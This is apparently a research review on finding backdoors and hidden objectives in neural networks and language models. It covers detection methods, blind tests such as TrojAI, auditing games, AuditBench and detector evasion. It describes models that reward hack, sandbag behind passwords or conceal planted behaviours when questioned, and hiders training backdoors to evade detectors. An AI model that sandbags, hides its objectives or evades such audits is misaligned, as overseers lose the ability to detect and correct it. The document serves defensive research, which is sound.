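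The method is also poorly suited to arbitrary triggers, because no ordinary prompt is close enough in meaning to a random string to lead a searcher to it. Two of the highest rankings did come from models in which such triggers switched off the refusal of harmful requests. But the anchors for those models were relatives rather than ancestors, and any two models trained separately to refuse requests may differ on harmful ones. The researchers think the signal was too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal test for this.

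It is only partly known how well a hider could train a backdoor to evade this method. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to do so, the signal weakened, but the backdoor then responded to fewer than half of its triggers. They tested only that backdoor. Even when no one has tried to evade the method, it gives the searcher only a list of suspicious subjects, which he must then judge himself.

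### Reading a difference through a lens

An activation difference is hard to put into words because a network's layers may represent the same idea in different ways. Minder and colleagues used the "logit lens", which applies the network's final step to a direction from a middle layer. This assumes the direction means the same thing in the middle layer as it would in the last one.

The J-lens, a more recent method, estimates how the remaining layers would transform the direction d. It measures how a small change at one layer affects the last layer and averages this effect over many passages of ordinary text. This gives a matrix J for each layer, and the searcher reads J·d instead of d. A refinement, the J++-lens, sorts the activations into eight clusters, calculates an average for each, and gives less weight to those that produce incoherent readings.

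Petrowitsch and colleagues used these lenses to compare methods that had been tested on different models. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-weight model, including a fixed reply, a recurring topic and compliance with harmful requests. They trained one of the five in two ways, which made six, and gave each a second version that left less trace on ordinary text, for a total of 12 test cases. Every method produced lists of tokens, and the researchers checked how high on the lists a word naming the hidden behaviour appeared.

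The best method was to read the differences between the weights through the J++-lens, which placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. The lens helped less consistently with activation differences, improving the results for only some backdoors. On the unmodified backdoors, comparing the two models' output probabilities on generic text worked as well as any other method.

Comparing activations or outputs often failed on the versions trained to show no sign of the backdoor on ordinary text. Comparing weights still worked on those versions, but it could miss a backdoor hidden by other changes, so no method withstood both kinds of evasion.

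The study also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. One method, which ranked tokens by how strongly the changed weights responded to them, put the trigger first or second for some backdoors. But it ranked the trigger just as high in a control model that was trained on the trigger and had no backdoor. Khilar's trigger-naming statistic measures something similar, so the same caution may apply. A searcher who finds a candidate trigger this way still has to run the model to see whether the candidate changes its behavior.

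Petrowitsch and colleagues do not claim to have built a detector. Their score requires a word that describes the hidden behaviour. A searcher would not know that word, and would have to read the lists and decide whether any words looked out of place.

### Asking questions about activations

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer natural-language questions about another model's activations. A searcher runs the suspect network on some text, passes its activations to the oracle, and asks what they represent. The searcher can ask the oracle any question, whereas a probe can test for only one property. Activation Oracles build on LatentQA, an earlier system that also interpreted activations by answering questions about them.

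According to Kabra and colleagues, the 2025 work on Activation Oracles found that varied training was the main reason the oracles could handle unfamiliar tasks. The best oracles matched other white-box methods at auditing models. One task was to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.

Kabra and colleagues, whose own system reads weights, object that an oracle can interpret only what the suspect network computes on the inputs it receives. They conclude that an oracle cannot reveal a hidden behaviour unless the searcher knows which inputs to try. This seems too strong for narrow fine-tuning, since Minder and colleagues found traces of it on unrelated text. It is more convincing for a backdoor that leaves no such traces, because the activations on unrelated text would then contain no sign of it for the oracle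 to interpret.

Another approach is to question the suspect model directly. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and state its trigger. Asking Anthropic's models about their goals had produced invented confessions, but a claimed trigger is easier to check because the searcher can enter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

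### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing aims to explain how a network turns an input into an output. For a backdoor, this means finding the parts that recognise the trigger, the parts that carry that signal through the layers, and the parts that produce the response.

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

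h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

For any one input, most of the f values are zero. The directions d, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a subject. A researcher can see which features are active, then remove or strengthen them to test what they do.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined the internals of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights as they ran. A fixed trigger made these models continue an English prompt in French or German. The paper compared the models' internal activity on triggered prompts with their activity on translation requests and ordinary text, and found features that identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly.

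Features that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the response. Separate features carried the signal through the network and tracked the new language later. Removing some of the signal-carrying features suppressed the foreign text, and strengthening certain features produced it without the trigger. A searcher who finds a trigger detector may therefore be able to tell when the trigger appears without knowing which part of the network to disable.

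The researchers knew both the trigger and the behaviour in advance, so the study explains a known backdoor but does not show that circuit tracing could discover an unknown one. They expect the division into recognising, carrying and responding to apply to other backdoors, even if the relevant layers differ. Qin and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour, which is closer to a real search, but their attempt failed on the more realistic backdoors.

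### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection compares how a network reaches its answer on a new input with how it reaches answers on inputs the searcher trusts. It can flag an input even if the answer looks normal. The searcher only needs a way to recognise that the process is unusual, whereas circuit tracing requires explaining what the network is doing. For example, ARC's defence for decision trees checks whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf.

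Neural networks have no equally clear sign to check. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) made an early attempt by grouping training examples by their activations, because a poisoned picture may receive the same label as a clean one but produce different activations. This method needs the poisoned training data, which a client who receives only the finished network does not have.

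Activation-matched fine-tuning can also serve as an anomaly detector. The trained anchor represents the suspect's ordinary computation, so a large disagreement between the two marks an input as unusual. Triggered prompts stood out strongly by this measure in Haselhorst and colleagues' tests, so the approach can work on known backdoors when a triggered input is present.

But a rare, innocent request may also produce activations unlike those on the trusted inputs, so an unusual computation is not necessarily a hidden function. A backdoor can also be missed, because it need not look unusual at any single point. The formula that Thomas Read found, for example, hides its trigger from a monitor that checks each gate separately. Nobody has shown how to define "unusual" for a large network in a way that reliably avoids both false alarms and missed backdoors.

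The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | An input with the trigger? | A clean reference model? | A guess about the hidden behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | No | No | Only that the trigger leads to one label |
| Trigger in the Haystack | No | No | Only to confirm a candidate |
| Linear probe | Not to build it, but to detect anything | No | A general one, such as unhelpfulness |
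| Activation differences, Minder and colleagues | No | Yes, the original model | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | No, but prompts with a related meaning help | Yes, but it need not be the original | No |
| Weight differences read through a lens | No | Yes, the original model | No, but someone must interpret the words |
| Activation Oracle | Yes, unless the function leaves a trace on other inputs | No | Enough to choose a question |
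| Circuit tracing, as in *LLM Forensics* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Working back from the behaviour, Qin and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Yes | No, but it needs trusted inputs | No |

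## How have searchers fared in blind tests?

Searchers have done well in blind tests when they could practise on similar networks and the hider had planted a strong, simple backdoor. They have done much worse on language models whose makers set out to mislead them. In a blind test, one team plants the hidden functions and another looks for them without knowing the answer. This is harder than most tests researchers give their own methods, because someone who already knows the trigger can unintentionally choose the layer or threshold that happens to reveal it.

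### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, began running large-scale blind tests in 2020. According to the final report on its TrojAI programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), each round concerned one task. The organisers trained a collection of networks, put backdoors in about half of them, and released some with labels so that research teams could build detectors. The teams sent their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran them on networks the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours and might raise its score by trial and error, so NIST held back another set of networks to check for this.

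The organisers trained 19,264 networks in all. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text, simple games, malware detection and language models with up to 9 billion weights. The early image rounds came with about 1,000 labelled practice networks. The organisers cut this number over time, sometimes to one clean and one backdoored network, because a real client might have very few examples.

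Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach. In the image and text rounds from 2020 to early 2023, the best team using it had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One team using weight statistics scored 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven later rounds, but only 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on one of the malware rounds.

Four teams had perfect scores in a 2024 round on language models. Even so, Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security problem and traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The round's design helps explain the difference, because the test set had only 12 models, every backdoor linked a fixed string to a fixed response, and the organisers admitted a backdoored model only if its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. A trigger based on a topic or on the course of a conversation would be much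 harder to reconstruct.

The researchers later tried the same four detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In a round on question answering, however, the median score fell by less than 0.05 when the backdoors were less reliable. Less reliable backdoors are not always harder to find, but a perfect score on reliable ones doesn't guarantee that a detector will find them. An unreliable backdoor would be enough for some hiders, such as those who could try the trigger many times.

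Detectors also tended to be specific to the round they were built for. Many still worked when the network design changed but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and adapting a method from images to text took a lot of work. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests the teams' methods missed different backdoors.

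False alarms were a problem throughout. A clean network that often confuses two categories can look as if it has a backdoor, and so can one that has learned a bad shortcut. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the network may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". The organisers tried to limit these false alarms by making their networks accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. A contractor might take less care, so a client could see more false alarms than the teams did.

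### Contests open to the public

Other researchers organised smaller contests in the same period. The Trojan Detection Challenge used image classifiers in 2022 and language models in 2023. That year, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper also published two small trained networks and asked people to work out the rule he had used to label their training data. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* reports solutions to both, and the one for the image network has been confirmed.

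Casper then led a 2024 competition that tested whether people could understand what a search method had found. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and told entrants about 12 of them. Each entrant produced pictures of the triggers, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options.

FEUD, an entry from the TrojAI researchers, had the second-highest average. It reconstructed a trigger, used one AI model to describe it in words, and used another to redraw it more realistically. On the 12 disclosed backdoors, participants chose correctly about 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. They recognised a clownfish sticker 92 per cent of the time, but did much worse with textures spread over the whole picture. Only 5 per cent recognised elephant skin or wood grain, and the best result for any texture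 was 27 per cent. The entrants knew what these triggers were, so even a searcher who knows the trigger may struggle to reconstruct it in a form that other people recognise.

### A language model with a hidden objective

Researchers who audit language models usually want to know what the hidden function is, as well as whether there is one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which four teams looked for a model's concealed objective. The model practised reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers instead of doing what its trainers want. The researchers had trained it not to reveal this when questioned. Three of the teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

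This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model that did have something hidden in it. The game included no decoys, which are models with nothing hidden that are designed to look suspicious, so it did not show how often the same teams would have wrongly flagged one. A later game included decoys, and the searchers did far worse.

### Models that hid their abilities

A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability in a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could reach the public with too few. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which three or four people prepared five models and a similar number of people tried to identify which ones were sandbagging.

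Two of the five models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The password proved that the model still had the ability and was not simply weak. The two sandbaggers worked differently:

- Cedar, a model with 70 billion weights, imitated an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a wide range of tasks. The hiders trained it to match the probabilities that the smaller model gave to each possible next token, as well as the tokens it chose.
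- Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its "password" was the layout of the list of tools in the prompt. The usual indentation of four spaces made it perform badly, and two spaces restored its ability.

The other three models had nothing hidden in them, but the hiders tried to make them look suspicious. They made Baobab, like Oak, overuse double negatives. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with the abilities of a small one.

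To win, the searchers had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for both models that were sandbagging and at 50 per cent or less for those that were not, and give the referee clear evidence. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, they had another 80 and could also train the models. They did not learn their first-phase results before the second phase began. The table gives their overall estimates.

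| Model | What it was | Estimate after first phase | Estimate after second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the searchers were right only about Oak. They wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar imitated the 8-billion-weight Llama model, which the searchers had as a trusted reference, so Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest weak model. The searchers were also partly lucky with Oak. They put the probability that it was sandbagging on the hacking exercises at 75 per cent, but were more suspicious of its results on a reasoning test, where it was performing normally.

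Training helped the searchers identify Cedar. They fine-tuned it on a single correct answer to a test question, and its scores rose sharply. The same method made them less suspicious of Maple. They became less suspicious of Oak too, but Oak sandbagged only on the hacking exercises, and they ran out of time before they could train any model on those. They finished with two correct answers out of five, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance.

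Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that the searchers could probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew by training on the tasks they had missed. Training on one demonstration of the right task always restored a sandbagger's full performance, but training also improved the scores of innocent models, so some false alarms would have been hard to avoid. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse requests, did not reliably restore performance or identify sandbaggers.

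Linear probes for deception would have given somewhat better answers in the first phase than the searchers did. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but they also reacted to the double negatives. The searchers could not tell which signals to trust, so they gave the probes little weight. The rules prevented the hiders from training their models against probes, but the hiders had noticed in earlier work that double negatives could set off a false alarm.

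After the game, the researchers tried other methods, including sparse autoencoders, probes trained specifically on sandbagging, and adding noise to the activations. These looked promising, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

The hiders' effort seems to have mattered a lot. In a practice game, where they made only a token attempt to win, reading transcripts and changing prompts mostly worked, although the searchers still missed one sandbagger. In the main game, the rules also prevented the searchers from working out which original model each suspect came from. A client who knows the original could use model diffing, and so might find more than the searchers did. The study had only one team of searchers and ten models across both games, which is too few to give a reliable success rate for any method.

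### AuditBench and automated searchers

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because players cannot play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the searcher and gave it many more models to examine. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, covering 14 hidden behaviours that include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations on AI safety.

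To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model had shown it. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. One version of this training used only examples of good concealment. The other also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made the models better at concealment.

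The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation and choose that model's system prompt. The researchers tested the agent with no other tool and with each of 12 extra tools. They ran 16 investigations per model in each setup, more than 11,000 in total. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

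The three most useful tools drew unusual text out of the suspect model. Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue a passage. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling lets the agent choose the first words of the model's answer. Each tool had two versions. In one, the agent wrote its own inputs, and in the other, a second AI model generated a varied set for it. The table gives success rates for these and some other tools.

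| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations run by Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9% |
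| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The large difference between the two versions suggests that the agent did not know how to use the tools well. It never tried simple text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools made the agent worse by giving it false leads. Attempts to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the suspect about a third as often as it did without them, and half of those investigations tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with some behaviours. With it, the agent found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 without it, but found the animal-welfare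 behaviour in only 37, compared with 60.

White-box tools gave mixed results. On models trained on documents, with the weaker concealment training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. One reported success involved a model that opposed AI regulation. Ordinary chat identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations, compared with 8 using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an Activation Oracle. But the researchers had used this model while developing the tools, so it was not an entirely fresh test. Two of the black-box tools found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations.

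User sampling worked particularly well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared the model's treatment of people from different companies and found the favouritism. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents. These models had learned the behaviour from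 documents describing it, so they could reproduce similar documents when continuing plain text. Microsoft's scanner for sleeper agents also relies on a model's tendency to repeat its training data.

The scoring was generous, since an auditor who reported ten planted behaviours would not be much help if nine of the reports were false. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

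Finding evidence was often easier than interpreting it. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that the right hypothesis is easy to check but hard to think of.

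### A network decoded by hand

A human searcher had the same difficulty with a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street. The firm published a network with all its weights and asked people to find out what it did. The network returned 0 for almost every input. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle.

Alex first saw that all the weights were whole numbers, so someone had built the network by hand. He then worked out the last two layers, which compared 16 numbers, each one byte long, with 16 fixed ones. For a computed number v and a fixed number x, they calculated

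ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

This is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. For example, if v is x + 1, the result is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. The network added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it returned 1 only if every number matched. Alex could read the 16 fixed numbers from the biases, but he did not know which input would produce them.

He tried to solve the whole network as a set of equations with a computer program. When the program did not finish, he simplified the network by merging neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated one another. This reduced about two million neurons to 75,000, but the program still did not finish. He then worked out the range of values each neuron could take and switched to a different kind of solver. After a day, it had reduced the problem to 20,000 variables and could get no further.

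Alex made progress when he stopped calculating and asked what kind of function a puzzle-maker would choose to defeat this sort of search. A hash function seemed likely, because it turns a text into a short string from which the text is very hard to recover. The layer widths also repeated 32 times, which would fit a calculation in 32 blocks. He gave the network some text, compared the values near the end of the network with several common hashes of the same text, and found that the MD5 hash matched.

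Alex now knew what the network did but still lacked the trigger. He spent two days studying an error that made the network calculate the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters, but this did not help him reverse the hash. He eventually guessed the answer. The designer had left hints that it was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried a list of the 10,000 most common words, which gives 100 million pairs, without success, but a longer list contained the answer.

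Alex understood the mechanism, but this did not reveal the trigger, just as having the verification key does not help anyone forge a signature. If the designer had used a long random string instead of two words, Alex would have had no practical way to find it. His success also depended on the puzzle being meant to be solvable. Unlike a trained network, this one had a regular structure and whole-number weights.

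### Do these results apply to functions that nobody planted?

Planted functions may be easier to find than others, which is the main reason to doubt that these results carry over. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they trained each behaviour into their models explicitly, with a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues had found that this kind of training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. A behaviour that developed gradually during a model's main training might be spread more widely through the network. TrojAI also required backdoors to work reliably, which may have made the backdoored networks easier to detect.

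Taylor and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. Their hiders trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that came to sandbag without such training might plan it in written reasoning that a searcher could read. The hiders also added distractions that an accidental process would be unlikely to produce. But a model that could detect that it was being investigated might resist in ways that a password-locked model cannot.

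They add that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. Sandbagging that arises by accident may therefore be easier to recognise from transcripts than these tests suggest, but harder to remove with a single demonstration.

AuditBench gives some reason not to treat planted functions as a single category. It used the same 14 behaviours and the same original model for every method of planting, but the average success rate was more than twice as high for the easiest method as for the hardest. Nobody knows which of those methods, if any, resembles the way a behaviour would arise by itself. A detector that works on several kinds of planted function is more likely to work on an accidental one than a detector that works on a single kind, but it might still fail.

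There is a little direct evidence that searchers can find functions nobody planted. TrojAI's detectors sometimes flagged clean networks because of natural trojans, and Reese and colleagues think the same methods could help find and fix such flaws. Jane Street also didn't know about the error in its network until Alex reported it. But a bad shortcut in an image classifier and a mistake in a hand-built calculation are much simpler than a function that makes a language model deceive its trainers.

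A searcher who finds a suspicious behaviour in a publicly released model may be unable to establish how it got there. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether anyone had deliberately installed censorship in the two Chinese models they examined. Blind tests avoid this uncertainty because the organisers know what they planted, but a searcher who finds something else gets no credit for it. AuditBench's researchers did not remove the original Llama model's own quirks, so their agent could correctly report one of these and still fail. In TrojAI, a detector that flagged a natural trojan lost points for a false alarm, even if an attacker could have used the weakness just like a planted backdoor.

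## What advantages does each side have when both adapt?

The hider's main advantage is that he can study the published detectors before he releases a network, and he needs only one gap in them. The searcher's main advantage is time, because the hider cannot change a network that other people have already stored. How much this helps her depends on what she has besides the network and how many false alarms she can investigate.

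### The order of moves

A contest over a single network usually has four stages:

1. Researchers publish detectors, often with their code.
2. The hider builds the network, knowing those detectors, and releases it.
3. The searcher scans the network with the published detectors and any private ones.
4. Researchers invent new methods, and the searcher scans the stored weights again.

The second stage can be decisive. Khilar's trigger-naming method survived several attempts to evade it but failed completely against two others.

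The searcher can keep secrets too. Haselhorst and colleagues assume that the hider knows how their method works, but not which ordinary prompts or random seed the searcher will use to train her comparison model. The hider must therefore prepare for a comparison model that has not been trained yet. These secrets protect the searcher less than a cryptographic key would, because the hider can guess roughly what ordinary prompts look like.

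Rescanning is like storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them years later. If someone found a fast way to solve lattice problems, searchers could check every stored cosine network for the 2022 backdoor. The discovery would not help them against the concealment that Bogdanov and colleagues proved, which holds even against unlimited computing power. Rescanning also cannot undo harm that a hidden function has already done, and customers who use a model over the internet have no copy to rescan.

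### What it costs to evade a detector

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that adversaries could defeat detectors that read activations by optimising against them, though this caused some loss of performance on the complex task of writing database code.

Two other detectors held up better in their developers' own tests. One, *SpecGuard* (2026), relies on a technique some services use to speed up a language model, in which a smaller model drafts the next few tokens and the larger model accepts or rejects them. *SpecGuard* treats unusual levels of agreement between the two models as a sign of a trigger. Its developers tried to train backdoors that would not show this sign, including some aimed at the particular draft model in use. Whenever they suppressed the sign strongly, the backdoor lost much of its effect. In one case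 where the backdoor stayed fully effective, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.92.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that start from blanked-out text and fill it in over several steps. Its detector measures how strongly a trigger influences the model's predictions. Training a backdoored model to reduce that influence also removed the backdoor.

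Both detectors measure the change that the backdoor is meant to produce, so a hider who suppresses the signal weakens the backdoor. Khilar's method examines weights that the backdoor can work without, which may be why one way of evading it had no downside for the hider. A searcher should therefore prefer signals that the backdoor needs. But such signals tend to appear only when a trigger arrives, so they help someone monitoring a model in use more than someone deciding whether to accept it. The evidence also covers only attacks that the detectors' own makers thought of.

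Using several detectors can make the hider's task harder. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) found that suppressing one sign of a backdoor made another more visible, but it does not claim that this trade-off is unavoidable.

### How the balance changes with the searcher's access

The table shows what each kind of access adds and what it still leaves open.

| What the searcher has | What it adds | What can still escape |
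|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Tests, questions and requests for explanations | A backdoor whose trigger she cannot guess |
| The weights | Weight statistics, activations and later rescanning | A change that looks like ordinary training |
| A clean reference model | A record of what fine-tuning changed | A backdoor that was already in the reference |
| The training data | A chance to find the poisoned examples | Tampering with the weights or the random numbers |
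| The whole training record | A chance to check each step | Tampered random numbers of unknown origin, or a forged record |

A searcher who sees only a model's outputs can do well until the hider adapts. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) asks a language model that classifies text to explain its answers, then checks whether the explanations rest on the text. For one model, this check reduced the success of common backdoors to near zero on four text datasets. Across all the tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3.7 per cent of clean inputs. Against backdoors that also disguised their explanations, its AUROC on news articles was between 0.37 and 0.57, about as good as guessing. A related score did slightly better, at 0.63 to 0.67.

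Petrowitsch and colleagues observe that the model from which a suspect was fine-tuned is often public, which gives a searcher a reference for comparison. One of Khilar's early experiments shows how much the choice of reference can matter. The trigger was "Zenith protocol:", and Khilar ranked all 49,152 tokens by how suspicious they looked in three backdoored networks. When the reference was a clean twin trained from the same random seed, which a real searcher would rarely have, the token "Zen" came second in all three. With an ordinary clean fine-tuned version, it came 12th, 37th and 24th, and with only the original model, 20th, 168th and 250th. The token "protocol" stayed in the top five throughout, so even the original model gave a useful clue. The comparison with the twin also used a more refined statistic, which may explain part of the difference.

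The training data would help the searcher most against a hider who had poisoned it, because his examples would be somewhere in it. It would not help her against a hider who had tampered with the randomness of training. Even a full record of the training might not expose him, because the proof for the 2022 cosine network still holds if the searcher has the data and the random numbers. She would also need to know where the random numbers came from. A record that contained the full key would be decisive against the obfuscated circuits in ARC's game, but a dishonest trainer could forge it, and she might have to repeat some of the training to check it.

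Records of how people use a network may also help the searcher. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the guarantee for the cosine network covers a single snapshot of the model, not a log of its use over time. The key holder adds the same secret pattern to an input each time he uses the backdoor, so a long log might reveal the repetition. The paper leaves open how large this risk is for the hider.

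### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a public site hosts a million models and 100 of them have backdoors. A searcher scans them all with a detector that catches 99 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. She catches 99 of the 100 but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean models, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the models she flags have backdoors.

If p is the share of models with backdoors, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

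share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When backdoors are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Catching every backdoor would add only one real alarm, while cutting the share of clean models wrongly flagged from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make about half of the alarms real.

Establishing such a low rate would be difficult. A detector that flags none of n clean networks could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate as high as 3/n, so the test would need about 30,000 clean networks, roughly three times as many as the TrojAI programme trained.

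Some existing detectors have far higher false-alarm rates. The language-model detector of Kabra and colleagues caught 94 per cent of one kind of backdoor but also flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. At those rates, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms on the site's million models, or more than 2,000 for every backdoor it caught.

A client who already distrusts her contractor is in a much better position. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a backdoor, an alarm from the 99 per cent detector raises that to about 92 per cent.

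A second detector with the same error rates could help the searcher on the public site reduce false alarms or make evasion harder, but not both under the same rule. If she acted only when both detectors raised an alarm, and they made their mistakes independently, she would have about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. But the mistakes may not be independent, since a clean network that has learned a bad shortcut might set off both detectors. A hider could also escape by fooling either one. If she acted when either raised an alarm, he would have to fool both, but she would have nearly 20,000 false alarms.

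Someone also has to investigate each alarm. In the sandbagging game at the UK AI Security Institute, the searchers spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model. At that rate, investigating the 10,098 alarms from the first detector would take one person about 240 working years. A method that suggests a trigger would shorten this, because the searcher could enter the suggested trigger and see whether the model misbehaved.

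### Cryptography and malware scanning

Vinod Vaikuntanathan told Quanta Magazine that the heuristic methods researchers use to study backdoors reminded him of "the 1950s and 1960s in cryptography". Cryptographers of that period built systems that worked, but they had no general theory of why those systems were secure. In 1988, Goldwasser and two colleagues produced the first digital signature scheme with a rigorous proof of security.

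If neuro-cryptanalysis develops the same way, the hider may benefit more than the searcher, because cryptographic proofs protect whoever holds the key, which here is the hider. The cryptographer Yuval Ishai told Quanta Magazine that most theoretical advances in cryptography eventually matter in practice. In this case, that could mean provable backdoors in the kinds of network people use.

For now, the comparison is more favourable to searchers. Code-breakers broke many ciphers that relied on heuristics, and most backdoors in language models also lack a proof that they are hard to find. A hider has less freedom than a cipher designer to choose the function that is hardest to break, because the hidden function has to fit inside a network that still does its ordinary job. Searchers also have some proofs, such as ARC's for decision trees.

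Malware scanning shows that a defence can be useful without being complete. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly identify every computer virus, but people still use scanners because they catch known threats with little effort. Malware authors can test their programs against scanners before releasing them, and scanner companies respond with updates that may let scanners recognise old files.

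A malware scanner can often recognise known malware by a distinctive piece of code. Two networks trained separately to have the same backdoor have different weights, so a fingerprint of one would not match the other. Analysts can also run a suspicious program on an isolated machine and watch what it does. This is less revealing for a backdoored network, because backdoors normally wait for a signal before they act, while only some malware does. Scanner companies also learn from large numbers of real attacks, whereas researchers have tested their detectors almost entirely on backdoored networks they made themselves.

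### When AI systems hide and search

AI systems could make follow-up investigations much cheaper. The agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench carried out more than 11,000 investigations, about as many as the alarms in the example above, and wrote only about 25,000 tokens in each. With its best tool, it succeeded only 58 per cent of the time, but it ran on a small model from 2025, so stronger models may do better. Its false-alarm rate is unknown, and if it often flagged models with no hidden function, the searcher would have the same problem as before.

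In AuditBench, language models also helped with the hiding, by producing the training material for the hidden behaviours and testing whether the finished models would reveal those behaviours when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues released both the models and the agent, so searchers can practise on the models, but hiders can also use the agent to practise evading detection.

An AI system might also read or change weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do both. Given only the weights, it named the game a small network had learned to play. It also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by editing 0.016 per cent of the model's weights. It could not tell from the weights which of two language models was prone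 to flattery, but it could when allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

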